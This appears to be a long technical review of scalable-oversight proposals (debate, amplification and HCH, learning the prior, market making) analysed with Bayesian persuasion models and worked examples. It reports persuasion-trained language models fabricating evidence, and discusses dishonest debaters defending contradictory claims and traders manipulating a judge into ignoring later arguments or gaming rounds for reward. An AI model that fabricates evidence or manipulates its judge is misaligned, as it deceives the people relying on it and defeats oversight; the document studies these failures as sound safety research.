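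Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, prove that colluding advisers never reveal more than competing ones, whatever the advisers' preferences, if and only if the environment is *Blackwell-connected*. In such an environment, whatever the others do, each adviser can alone bring about any more informative outcome that the advisers could produce together. If collusion did reveal more, at least one adviser would have to prefer the collusive outcome to the competitive one, and in a Blackwell-connected environment that adviser could reveal the extra information alone.

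This compares competition with collusion, not with full information. Two advisers who both profit from the judge's ignorance may stay silent whether they compete or collude. There is some evidence that competition helps in practice. Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion* found in a laboratory experiment that two competing advisers who took turns revealed more in total than one adviser did.

### Where disclosure fails

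The argument of Milgrom and Roberts requires that the judge can check the facts and that advisers can show evidence without effort or expense. It also requires that, for every missing fact that would change the decision, some adviser knows that fact and gains by revealing it.

Suppose the firm has missed a payment and its trade isn't seasonal, so the full-information posterior is 0.5 and the lender should refuse. If the competitor doesn't know about the missed payment, nobody mentions it. The lender's estimate stays at 0.1 and it makes the loan, although the loan's expected value on the full evidence is −0.5. The result is the same if the second adviser is a broker who knows everything but earns a commission on each loan.

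Competition can even lead advisers to withhold information. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two companies each sell a drug that works for a given patient with probability 0.2. Half of patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug's probability of working is above 0.5. Each company can either let patients learn whether its own drug works for them or reveal nothing.

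| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 reveals nothing | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.20 |
| Company 1 reveals | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.34, 0.34 |

The entries are the shares of patients who buy from companies 1 and 2. Whatever the other company does, each sells more by revealing nothing, so patients learn nothing. Patients who always buy then get a working drug 20% of the time, compared with 36% under full information. The companies would reveal everything if they colluded. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium if each can test the other's drug, because each then gains by exposing the other's failures. More rivals can help when each discloses only its own quality, but in the model from *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (Au and Kawai, 2020), disclosure becomes complete only as the number of rivals grows without limit.

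Advisers may also fail to coordinate. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe firms that would all like the public to know two facts, but would prefer that it know neither rather than only one. If each firm can reveal just one fact, and a different firm holds each, there is an equilibrium in which both stay silent. (Systems that cooperate in pooling their evidence face different obstacles.)

The firm may also not answer its competitor if proving that its trade is seasonal requires an audit that costs more than the loan is worth to it. Adding advisers may not solve this, because each may leave the expense to the others. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* describes cases where disclosure is costly and an extra adviser leaves the judge worse off. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that no adviser can bury another's evidence under useless messages. That is reasonable if the judge is an ideal Bayesian, but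 not if the judge is a lawyer who has to read a 3,000-page contract.

If the lender can't check claims, every firm with a missed payment will say its trade is seasonal. Of the 300 such firms in the earlier table, only 100 are telling the truth. A lender that believes them all makes 300 loans, 120 of which default, for a loss of 60. A lender that ignores the claim refuses them all and makes nothing. With full information, the lender would lend to the 100 seasonal firms and gain 40. Unverifiable claims therefore cost the lender 40 even if it ignores them, and 100 if it believes them.

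Honest reports also lose value if the judge knows that other reports may be forged, a problem that *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies. Suppose the prosecutor can replace a third of the investigation's reports with "guilty". With the same investigation, the judge then sees a "guilty" report for all 30 guilty defendants and about 43 innocent ones. That report raises the judge's probability of guilt only to 0.41, so the judge acquits everyone.

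Language models that learn to persuade start to fabricate evidence. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey court, with a larger model as the juror. Each trial had a fixed list of evidence. The reward was the rise in the juror's probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. With the smaller of the two main models, training increased the average rise from 0.49 to 0.86 when the juror's initial probability was 0.1. Fabricated claims increased from about one per trial to more than six.

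Some of the fabrication wasn't deliberate. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether fabricated claims were true, later versions accepted more of them than earlier versions. The best compromise between persuasion and honesty combined guidance on acceptable strategies with a penalty for misaligned ones. However, the model applying the penalty could check each claim against the list of evidence, and a judge who knows less than the AI system has no complete list. The prosecutors also had no opponent, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the fabrication a rival would have exposed.

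### Advisers who share some of the user's aims

Opposition isn't the only way to make someone want each fact known. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, consider a user with several AI advisers, each with its own aims. None needs to be well aligned with the user, but some mixture of their aims must be. Let $u(a,y)$ be the user's utility from action $a$ when the state of the world is $y$, and $U_i(a,y)$ the utility of adviser $i$. There must be weights $w_i \ge 0$ that sum to 1, and a constant $c$, such that for every action and every state

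$$\Big|\sum_i w_i\,U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\Big| \le \varepsilon.$$

Their example is a doctor whose AI advisers come from drug companies. Suppose each of two advisers values the patient's benefit but adds 0.2 if the doctor prescribes its own company's drug. If those are the only two drugs, the average of the advisers' utilities is the patient's benefit plus 0.1 whichever the doctor chooses. The constant removes the 0.1, so $\varepsilon = 0$. If the doctor can also prescribe a generic that neither company sells, the average includes the extra 0.1 for the companies' drugs but not for the generic, and the best constant leaves $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

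Each adviser commits in advance to a rule for how it will converse, much as a company fixes a model's weights before release. All the advisers have the same evidence. The user, who may have evidence of their own, knows the rules and responds as well as possible. The benchmark is the expected utility of the full-information decision, which is the best decision given $K$, the advisers' and user's combined evidence. Collina and colleagues prove that if a single perfectly aligned adviser could lead the user to that decision, then in every equilibrium the user's expected utility is within $2\varepsilon$ of the benchmark.

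The proof starts from the fact that, in equilibrium, no adviser would gain by switching to the fully helpful rule. If one did switch, the user would make the full-information decision, whichever adviser it was. That outcome is therefore no better than the equilibrium for any adviser, or for the weighted average of their utilities. This average, adjusted by the constant, differs from the user's utility by at most $\varepsilon$ in each of the two outcomes, so the full-information decision can be better for the user by at most $2\varepsilon$. For the doctor with a generic drug available, the loss is at most 0.1.

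The advisers must respond to each other for this to work. Collina and colleagues show why with the example of a court where two thirds of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer each have some stake in correct verdicts, and their utilities add up to the judge's, but each plans as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence designs a report that clears every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. Of 300 defendants, the judge acquits 200, half of them guilty, and so gets 200 verdicts right, the same number as by convicting everyone. An adviser that has learnt to persuade a judge on its own, as in consultancy, may therefore add little when a second adviser joins it.

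Collina and colleagues also analyse a user who tests all the advisers and then relies only on the best. This user does within $2\varepsilon$ of what a perfectly aligned adviser could achieve, even if such an adviser couldn't lead the user to the full-information decision, for example because the conversation is too short to convey the evidence.

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mixture of misaligned advisers can match a user. They had one language model score 1,000 moral scenarios under a prompt representing the user, then under 100 rewordings of that prompt representing the advisers. The best weighted mixture had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single adviser. For film ratings, where the average rating from real viewers represented the user, the error was 71% to 75% lower, depending on the method. An unweighted average of the advisers did worse on film ratings than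 the best single adviser. Mixtures of nine language models also matched individual survey respondents' opinions better than any single model did.

These results support the idea that mixtures are better aligned, but they measure average error, while the theorem as stated needs a limit on the error for every action and state. Rewordings of one prompt may also differ in ways that favor this result more than the differences between competing companies' products would. If each adviser's errors are independent and average to zero, enough advisers will satisfy the condition. For ten treatments, ten possible illnesses and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, by the paper's formula, about 1,660 advisers are needed to be 95% sure that a plain average works. A well-chosen weighted average may need far fewer, but no number is enough if all the advisers share the same error.

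In a separate test, Collina and colleagues computed equilibria for small tables of utilities with up to six advisers, in the version where the user picks one adviser. The user's utility never fell below the theoretical minimum and was often well above it, and adding a second adviser significantly improved it in most cases. The test didn't use language models to persuade anyone. The theory also assumes that advisers find an equilibrium, which can be very hard to compute, and that the user draws correct conclusions from everything they say.

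### Debaters and claims the judge can't check

In the debate game, both debaters can be copies of the same model. They then have the same facts, and any fact that would change the verdict helps one of them. Milgrom and Roberts's argument works best in this situation, as long as the judge can check the facts.

The guarantee from Collina and colleagues doesn't cover debaters who care only about winning. One debater gets 1 if the judge says yes and the other gets 1 if the judge says no, so any weighted average of their rewards depends only on the verdict, not on whether it is correct. If the judge gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the smallest possible $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, which makes the guarantee empty. The guarantee doesn't cover the prosecutor and defence lawyer either, yet they investigate until the judge is certain, so its condition isn't necessary for full disclosure.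 However, their success depends entirely on honest reports.

Suppose instead that two such debaters argue about whether a firm's trade is seasonal, and the judge can check nothing they say. They can make the same statements whether it is seasonal or not, and the judge reacts to those statements in the same way. Both cases are therefore the same zero-sum game, and with best play each side wins as often in one as in the other, so the verdict carries no information about the firm's trade. Gentzkow and Kamenica mention a 2002 result by Marco Battaglini in which two advisers can reveal everything through unverifiable statements if the question has several dimensions. In that model, though, each adviser's interests match the judge's along some dimension, which is not true of a debater who cares only about winning.

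Even a limited ability to check claims changes this. Suppose the lender can demand a firm's accounts, and a firm caught lying loses the loan and pays a fine. If the lender checks a random tenth of claims, lying is profitable unless the fine is at least nine times what the loan is worth to the firm. Checks work better if a competitor who knows the firm's trade asks for one whenever a claim is false. Lying then always fails, and any fine is enough to deter it. The competitor must also lose something by challenging true claims, or it could challenge every claim and the lender would have to check them all.

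A rival can tell the lender what to check, but can't make an uncheckable fact checkable. When an AI system can't put its knowledge into a form the lender can check, debaters who care only about winning can at best lead the lender to the decision that the checkable part of $K$ supports.

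## Working out what amplification converges to

Debaters who want opposite verdicts may have reason to hide facts. In amplification, the copies of the model that help a person answer a question have no rival aims. The risk is that the person will split the question badly or make mistakes when combining the replies into an answer, which they must do without seeing all the evidence behind them.

### The training loop

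Christiano and colleagues write $H$ for the human and $X$ for the model. To answer a question, $H$ puts a subquestion to $X$, reads the reply, asks another, and after a fixed number of subquestions gives a final answer. Together they form a system called $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$. Four processes run side by side:

1. $H$ answers a sample of questions with help from $X$, and the system records every subquestion and answer.
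2. A second model, $H'$, learns from these records to imitate how $H$ splits questions and combines replies.
3. $H'$ takes over from $H$ and answers many more questions with help from $X$.
4. $X$ trains to give those same answers directly, without subquestions. This step is *distillation*.

At first $X$ answers at random, so $H$ can answer only the easy questions. Once $X$ has learnt to answer those, $H$ can use $X$ to answer slightly harder ones, which $X$ then learns to answer.

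One test task shows the progression. A rule sends each of 64 items to another item, and the question is where an item ends up after the rule is applied $k$ times. $H$ can look up the result of a single application and splits longer chains roughly in half.

| Stage | Chains within reach | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 3 | 3 = 1 + 1 + 1 |
| 2 | 4 to 7 | 7 = 3 + 3 + 1 |
| 3 | 8 to 15 | 15 = 7 + 7 + 1 |
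| 4 | 16 to 31 | 31 = 15 + 15 + 1 |
| 5 | 32 to 63 | 63 = 31 + 31 + 1 |

On all five tasks, $X$ learnt almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. That model needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while amplification called on $H$ only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task. But $H$ was a short program, and Christiano and colleagues say the experiments provide no evidence on whether people can split interesting real questions into smaller ones.

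Errors can build up from stage to stage. Suppose distillation introduces an error 1% of the time at each stage, errors are independent, and one wrong reply makes the final answer wrong. Each answer after stage 1 depends on two replies from the stage before, so a stage 5 answer involves 31 replies, counting itself, and its accuracy is $0.99^{31}$, or about 73%. In the experiments, accuracy fell only slightly from one level to the next.

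### The limit, and one judge with all the evidence

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines $\text{Amp}(M)$ as a human answering questions with access to a model $M$, and imitative amplification as repeatedly training $M$ to imitate $\text{Amp}(M)$. If the imitation became perfect, training would stop changing the model, and

$$M = \text{Amp}(M).$$

The model would then answer every question exactly as the human would with the model's help. HCH is the idealised version, in which humans replace the model at every level. Paul Christiano, who defined it, hoped it would give a precise meaning to a person's enlightened judgment.

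HCH differs from a judge who has taken in all of $K$, because nobody in the tree sees everything. In the hospital's supply contract example, the lawyer at the top gives 300 helpers ten pages each and asks whether those pages let the supplier raise prices alone. The helper with page 212 finds that a committee must approve increases, and answers no. The helper with page 1,840 finds that the supplier appoints the committee, and also answers no. Neither has misread anything, but the lawyer signs a contract that a reader of both pages would send back. If the helper with page 212 had asked further copies who appoints the committee, they would have found the answer on page 1,840. The tree can match the single reader only if somebody asks the question that connects the clauses.

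More generally, divide $K$ into parts $K_1, \dots, K_m$, and let $s_i$ be the answer that comes back about part $K_i$. An ideal Bayesian at the top reaches the full-information posterior if

$$P(Y \mid s_1, \dots, s_m) = P(Y \mid K).$$

The answers must therefore preserve everything relevant about the evidence, including how it bears on other evidence. For the lender, "the firm missed a payment" and "its trade is seasonal" are enough, but helpers' reports of how far each fact moves the log-odds by itself are not, because the two facts interact.

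Limited time is another difference. A tree with ten levels, in which each person can ask ten questions and works on the problem for one day, contains more than 1.1 billion people. They have to convey to each other in writing whatever one person would need years of study to understand.

### Going round in circles

HCH may not have a single answer. In an example from Rohin Shah, each person has a budget that limits how many levels of people can be below them.

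| Person | Question | Budget | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is 100 + 100? | 3 | Asks person 2 for 2 × 100 |
| 2 | What is 2 × 100? | 2 | Asks person 3 for 100 + 100 |
| 3 | What is 100 + 100? | 1 | Answers 150 |

Person 2 passes 150 up to person 1, who gives it as the final answer. A larger budget doesn't help if people keep splitting the question this way and the last person still answers 150. An endless tree has no last person, and any number is consistent with the rules as long as both questions get the same answer. Training can also preserve the mistake. If $X$ starts by answering 150 to both questions, $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ also answers 150, and $X$ is trained to keep giving that answer.

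The problem disappears if every subquestion is smaller than its parent question, on some measure that can't keep falling forever, and people answer the smallest questions themselves. For example, a person could find 100 + 100 by asking for 10 + 10 and adding a zero, and the next person could find 10 + 10 by asking for 1 + 1 and adding a zero.

If subquestions are always smaller than the question they come from, and the human always responds to the same replies in the same way, HCH has only one answer to each question. Suppose two versions of HCH with the same human gave different answers to some questions. On the smallest such question, both versions would answer every subquestion identically, so the human would see the same replies and give the same answer, which contradicts the assumption. The single answer can still be wrong, for example if the human believes that 1 + 1 is 3.

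The condition is stricter than necessary. In one of Christiano and colleagues' tasks, $H$ looks for the first step on the shortest route through a network and begins by asking $X$ that same question. $H$ then gets a second suggestion, which may be a random neighbouring point, checks that both are connected to the start, and keeps the one closer to the destination. This circularity does no harm because each pass can replace a bad answer with a better one.

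A question like whether the hospital should sign has no obvious measure of size. One precaution against circular arguments is to pass down the list of questions already asked, so that person 3 could see that "100 + 100" had come up before. In a debate, an opponent can point out a circular argument if it fits in the transcript.

### Knowing everything the system knows

Even with a single answer, the tree might miss information the AI system has. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano proposed a test for this called *ascription universality*. It compares a question-answering system $A$, such as HCH, with another computation $C$, such as a neural network and its training.

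We can find out what $A$ believes by asking it. $C$ may not answer questions honestly, or at all, so Christiano allows any reasonable way of inferring its beliefs. For example, we might infer from a chess program's moves that it expects black to win a certain line of play. $A$ has to do better than every set of beliefs we could reasonably attribute to $C$.

No system can be "better" in the obvious sense of being more accurate on every quantity. Even someone who learns a true fact will move further from the truth on some claims, as the fully informed lender does when a seasonal firm with a missed payment defaults.

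Christiano therefore uses a third viewpoint. Let $\mathbb{E}_1$ and $\mathbb{E}_2$ be two sets of beliefs, written as expectations, and let $\mathbb{E}$ be the expectations of an outsider comparing them. Then $\mathbb{E}_1$ *dominates* $\mathbb{E}_2$, from the outsider's viewpoint, if

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}_1, \mathbb{E}_2)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_1[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}_1, \mathbb{E}_2)\big]$$

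for every bounded quantity $X$ and every suitable property $\Phi$. A property is suitable if it is simple to state and doesn't depend on infinitely precise values. In words, whatever the outsider learns about the two sets of beliefs, their best estimate of $X$ is what they expect the first set to give. If the first set gives 0.2 and the second gives 0.4, the outsider believes 0.2.

An outsider who knows only the default rates in the lender's table can check this for the firms with a missed payment. For these firms, the half-informed forecast is always 0.4 and the fully informed forecast is either 0.5 or 0.2.

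| What the outsider learns | Default rate | Average fully informed forecast | Average half-informed forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The half-informed forecast is 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The fully informed forecast is 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| The fully informed forecast is 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The fully informed forecast matches the default rate in every row. The half-informed forecast fails in the last two, so it doesn't dominate.

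The result depends on the outsider because the outsider may know something that neither forecaster does. An outsider who knows that a firm has just lost its main customer might put the probability of default at 0.6 even after hearing a fully informed forecast of 0.2. For that outsider, the forecast no longer dominates. Christiano's example is a debate judged by Alice, which can't be universal from his viewpoint unless he believes that Alice knows everything he knows. Similarly, a company's engineers might correctly conclude, from their own viewpoint, that their system serves its users well, while users with different beliefs disagree. Christiano hoped that a better definition would remove this dependence, perhaps by defining justified belief directly, but he saw no immediate way to do it.

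If $A$ dominates $C$ from the judge's viewpoint, $A$'s answer is approximately the full-information posterior $P(Y \mid K)$, where $K$ consists of what $A$ and $C$ believe. To see why, let the outsider be the judge, and let $\Phi$ describe everything that $A$ and $C$ believe, as precisely as the definition allows. The left side of the equation is then the judge's probability for $Y$ after learning those beliefs, and the right side is $A$'s own answer. Domination is still a condition on what the judge expects, though, and the judge could be wrong to trust $A$.

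No fixed system can dominate every computation, since there is always a more sophisticated computation. Christiano therefore lets $A$ grow with $C$, ideally staying only slightly more powerful, and calls a family of such systems universal if, for each $C$, some member dominates it. No one has proved whether HCH is universal. Christiano doubts it would be universal if people in the tree could receive arbitrarily complex messages, because some messages would make them behave badly. But restricting the messages also removes any knowledge that people can use only when they see a lot of material at once.

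### Knowledge that comes from data

A hard case for universality is a computation that searches for a simple program fitting past data, then uses the program to answer new questions. The program may rely on a rule of thumb that nobody can derive by argument, such as "this poker player's eyes twitch when he bluffs". The people in HCH have no reason to believe the rule unless they can see the data. If they can, they can work out how probable the data would be if the rule were true, and so learn to trust the rule.

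In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Barnes described the same difficulty for debate. A debater may know from trying both methods many times that analysing a physics problem through conservation of energy usually works better than adding up forces. In principle, the debater could claim that the method worked on each half of the training examples and let the opponent challenge either half. But an efficient learner doesn't remember how well a rule did on every example. Barnes concluded that debate would need another component to reach everything the model knows.

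That component is *learning the prior*, Christiano's original name for imitative generalisation. It goes through the data once and produces a set of notes, $z$, that a person can use for any later question. Let $x_i$ be an example from the data, such as a photo, and $y_i$ its label. With $P_H$ for the human's probabilities, the best notes are

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \Big[\log P_H(z) + \sum_i \log P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z)\Big].$$

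The first term is how plausible the person finds the notes before seeing any data, and the second is how well they think the notes predict the labels.

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* illustrates this with photos of dogs. All the huskies in the labelled photos are on snow, but some in the new photos are on grass. A neural network may learn that white pixels at the bottom of a photo mean "husky", since that rule fits the labelled photos perfectly. The figures below, including the ten labelled photos of huskies, are invented.

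| | "A husky is a large, fluffy dog like a wolf" | "A husky is any dog on snow" |
|---|---|---|
| Human's prior | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Log prior | −1.6 | −6.9 |
| Log likelihood of ten labels, at 0.9 each | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Total | −2.7 | −8.0 |
| Probability of "husky" for a husky on grass | 0.9 | 0.05 |

The photos don't distinguish between the two sets of notes, so the choice depends on the human's prior. Enough contrary data would outweigh that prior. If a poodle on snow has a 0.05 chance of being labelled "husky" under the first set and a 0.9 chance under the second, each such photo labelled "husky" shifts the log odds by 2.9 towards the second. Two of these photos would outweigh the initial gap of 5.3.

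A person can't score every possible set of notes, so models learn to imitate the person's judgments of plausibility and fit while the search runs. People then use the winning notes to label a sample of the new photos, and a final model learns to imitate those labels. People therefore make the step from snow to grass, and the models only have to imitate them on the kinds of cases in the models' training data.

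For harder subjects, it isn't clear what the notes should look like. Writing down everything a vision model knows about dogs would produce an extremely long text. Barnes also considers notes in the form of a neural network with written labels on its parts. A false label, such as "husky detector" on the part that detects snow, would fit the training photos as well as a true one. But a person who saw that ears, tail and coat had no effect on this "husky detector" would find the label implausible and give those notes a low prior. This only works if people understand the network well enough to notice such mismatches.

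### One best set of notes

The formula selects a single explanation, but the full-information posterior includes every explanation the data leave open. Suppose three sets of notes fit the labelled photos equally well and all others fit badly. The first describes huskies as fluffy, wolf-like dogs (prior 0.04). The other two each add a requirement to that description, pale eyes in one (0.03) and curled tails in the other (0.03). After seeing the data, an ideal Bayesian gives the three sets probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

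A new photo shows a fluffy, wolf-like dog with brown eyes and a straight tail. The first set of notes is the most probable, at 0.4, and gives a 0.9 chance that the dog is a husky. The other two sets have probability 0.3 each and give a 0.2 chance. The posterior chance of a husky is $0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.48$, so someone who used only the most probable notes and answered 0.9 would be much too confident.

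*Notes on Learning the Prior* observes that concrete descriptions of the scheme all seem to yield a single best explanation of this kind, known as a maximum a posteriori estimate. Barnes told AXRP that the search was instead meant to find the best *distribution* over explanations. The notes would then include uncertainty, for instance by giving each of the three descriptions a weight.

A different score makes this work. Let $q(h)$ be the weight that the notes give to explanation $h$, and let $D$ be the data. The score is

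$$\sum_h q(h) \log P_H(D \mid h) \;-\; \sum_h q(h) \log \frac{q(h)}{P_H(h)}.$$

The first sum rewards explanations that fit, and the second penalises notes for departing from the human's prior. The weights with the highest score are exactly the posterior probabilities. The three descriptions fit equally well, so only the penalty matters. Putting all the weight on the first description gives a penalty of $\log 25$, or 3.2, while weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give $\log 10$, or 2.3.

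### The smooth prior

In *Learning the smooth prior*, Irving describes a separate problem that remains even if the notes can express uncertainty. To score a long set of notes, someone must judge how plausible the notes are as a whole, but people can judge only a few statements at a time.

Irving's example starts with "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" and three rewordings of it. If each statement has a probability of 0.9, the probability that all four are true is also about 0.9, because they are either all true or all false. Adding the unrelated statement that tomatoes are usually red, also at 0.9, lowers the joint probability to about 0.8. Someone who treated all five as independent would get 0.59. With a thousand rewordings, the same mistake would make sensible notes look impossible.

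Grouping statements that are rewordings of each other doesn't fully solve this. Irving expects the notes to come from a neural network that can produce endless statements and shift gradually from ones about huskies to ones about tomatoes, with no clear line between related and unrelated statements.

Another approach is to ask people about small groups of statements and calculate the rest. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that pairs aren't always enough. Each line below has three statements about one roll.

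| Statements | Each one | Each pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "1 or 4" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "2 or 3" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

A judge who knew only the probabilities of single statements and pairs of statements couldn't tell the two cases apart, even though the statements in the second case can't all be true. A dishonest debater could use those probabilities to defend contradictory notes.

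Rohin Shah suggested having debaters settle the probability of the notes by repeatedly halving the text until their disagreement is about a single sentence. But the last question would be how probable that sentence is given all the others, and Irving didn't know how to pose this question so that people could judge it accurately. He hoped that small groups might still give a good enough approximation, with a margin for error, provided that researchers understood when the approximation fails.

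One reason to want a probability for the notes as a whole is that answers to separate questions can rely on conflicting assumptions. Irving borrows an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, in which economic stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it doesn't. An AI system could defend both policies in separate debates without contradicting itself in either. One set of notes for both questions would need a single assumption about how supply responds to prices.

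### Experiments on splitting up questions

In an early experiment with people, the research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether judges who each see a small part of an argument can jointly evaluate it. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, and another expert added quotations as rebuttals. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold, and a claim passed only if every step passed.

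| What the judges saw | Accuracy | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 0.55 | 8% |
| The claim and quotations | 0.65 | 36% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 0.69 | 42% |

These figures cover only 49 arguments, and they make the method look better than it is because Ought chose the rules for combining judgments separately for each row after seeing the data. With other rules, accuracy on the largest arguments fell to 0.59 or 0.55. The experiment couldn't show whether adding subclaims made a difference. Requiring every step to pass also rejects many true claims. The largest arguments had 4.2 steps on average, so even if judges independently accepted each valid step 81% of the time, only about 42% of true claims would pass.

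Some mistakes came from splitting up the evidence. Ought found quotations that on their own made a false claim more than 60% likely, although the whole review made it less than 10% likely. One such claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The review called them "kids" and "brats", but details scattered through the text showed that they were adults, and no short quotation could correct the impression. In other cases, a whole paragraph conveyed that a film was good without any one sentence doing so. The experiment was harder than HCH in one respect, because judges couldn't ask follow-up questions about what they hadn't seen.

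Language models do much better on some problems when they work in steps, but explicit planning may add little. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) reports results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A model got 33.1% right when it answered directly, 93.2% when it wrote out its reasoning, and 92.7% when it made a plan and then carried it out. Its answers averaged 468 tokens (short pieces of text) with a plan and 396 with written reasoning alone. In both of these methods, the model had access to the whole problem throughout.

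*Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a separate model to write subquestions, usually two for each mathematics problem. Adding them to the prompt raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt and the share solved at least once in several attempts. Here too the solver saw the full problem, so the subquestions served as hints. The training also relied on checkable answers, which amplification is meant to work without.

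*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) comes closer to a real division of labour, although it reverses the usual roles. GPT-5-mini split each question into an average of 8.86 subtasks, proposed an answer to each, and rated its confidence. People received 20% of the subtasks, and the model combined the results. On questions from HLE, an extremely hard test, this was the only arrangement that scored above zero, with two correct answers, one about a note in a Scarlatti sonata and one about the permeability of textiles.

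Splitting helped with those questions because it gave people something specific to look up. It suits questions where each step is a separate search and the results form a simple chain. The film reviews were harder because the meaning of one passage depended on others that the judge couldn't see.

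## Working out what market making converges to

In HCH, many people each judge part of the evidence and nobody sees all of it. Market making uses one judge, who reads arguments from a single model while a second model learns to predict the judge's final opinion. If the predictions are good, the developer can later use the second model to get the judge's informed opinion without anyone repeating the arguments.

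### The procedure

In the training that *AI safety via market making* proposes for yes-or-no questions, the predictor acts like a market maker, who quotes a price, and the other model acts like a trader.

1. The predictor reads the question and the arguments so far, and forecasts the judge's final probability for "yes". Call this forecast $p_t$.
2. The trader, which can put its own questions to the predictor, adds an argument meant to change the forecast as much as possible.
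3. The two repeat these steps until the forecasts settle or the rounds run out.
4. The judge reads all the arguments and gives a final probability, $p^*$.

In each round, the predictor's loss is

$$-p^*\log p_t - (1-p^*)\log(1-p_t),$$

and the trader earns $|p_{t+1}-p_t|$. The loss is the logarithmic rule with the judge's final probability in place of an outcome, so the predictor does best by giving the average final probability it expects.

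Hubinger argues for the target by analogy with a market. Suppose a share that pays \$1 if the judge ends up saying "yes" costs 20 cents. Anyone with an argument that will raise the price to 40 cents can buy shares, make the argument and sell for double what they paid. A price that nobody can exploit in this way reflects every argument, including those nobody has made. Hubinger concludes that a settled forecast is what the judge would think after seeing all the relevant information.

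The trader must care only about the current round, a property Hubinger calls *myopia*. Suppose the forecasts follow the lender's current opinion. A trader rewarded for its total effect across rounds could mention the missed payment and later the seasonal trade, moving the lender from 0.1 to 0.4 and back to 0.2. That earns 0.5, while disclosing both facts together earns 0.1. Hubinger notes a similar objection to an older proposal by Katja Grace, which pays a possible liar for every change of mind. Paul Christiano concluded that the proposal wouldn't work because the liar would split the evidence into ever smaller pieces.

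### How many rounds the lender needs

In the lender's problem, both models know both facts about the firm, but the lender knows only what the trader discloses. As before, the trader can't misreport a fact, and the lender's probability is 0.4 with the missed payment alone, 0.085 with the seasonal trade alone and 0.2 with both.

If there is only one round, the predictor can't settle on 0.2, because the trader would then mention only the missed payment and leave the lender at 0.4. If the predictor expected that and said 0.4, the trader would mention only the seasonal trade and leave the lender at 0.085. Neither can improve when the predictor says 0.243, halfway between 0.4 and 0.085, and the trader chooses between the two facts at random.

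A second round lets the trader either add the missing fact or add nothing. The predictor would forecast 0.3 given the missed payment and 0.143 given the seasonal trade, so its opening forecast is halfway between these, at 0.221. Each further round halves the gap between the opening forecast and 0.2, which brings the forecast to 0.211 with three rounds and 0.2001 with ten.

Hubinger's claim therefore holds here in the limit of many rounds, partly because there are only two facts and the lender weighs them correctly.

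### Opinions that settle in the wrong place

Rohin Shah's worry that a judge's opinion can settle without being correct applies to judges less reliable than this lender. One commenter on the post imagined a model telling the judge to run out of the room. The judge would never read the later arguments, so the forecast would be stable. A message that persuades the judge to ignore everything after it would have the same effect.

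Hubinger's main defence against lies is cross-examination. Each argument comes with a copy of the trader as it was when it wrote the argument, and the trader can question this copy in the next round. This works only for lies that questioning can expose. Exposing one moves the forecast back, which earns the trader a reward, and if the predictor already accounts for the exposure, the lie won't move the forecast in the first place.

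Some questions may also take longer to settle than any in training. Another commenter gave the example of asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea, which people were still arguing about centuries later. If training always stops after a fixed number of rounds, the predictor learns the judge's opinion at that point, which may depend mostly on the judge's background. Hubinger would instead train until opinions settle, but said he couldn't really tell how the model would treat a question that needs more rounds than any it had seen.

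### A thousand coins

Shah also gave a case in which the procedure fails even though nobody lies. Someone flips many coins, and the question is how many landed heads. The models see every coin, but the judge can look at only one per round. The judge counts the heads seen so far and adds half the number of unseen coins, which is the right estimate if the trader picks coins at random.

Suppose there are 1,000 coins, 530 of them heads, and ten rounds. The judge's estimate of the number of heads starts at 500, and each coin the trader reveals moves it up or down by 0.5. If the trader picks coins at random, the predictor can't tell which way the next one will move the estimate, so its forecast also moves by about 0.5 every round. The forecasts don't settle, and the trader keeps earning. After ten rounds, the judge's estimate must be between 495 and 505. The best opening forecast is 500.3, while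 the full-information answer is 530.

Hubinger had expected the predictor to give the true count from the start, which would leave the trader nothing to earn. Shah pointed out that the trader does better by choosing coins unpredictably. Hubinger replied that such a trader isn't myopic in his sense, because it accounts for how its habits have shaped the predictor. He wants a trader that treats the predictor as fixed. Shah doubted that training would produce one.

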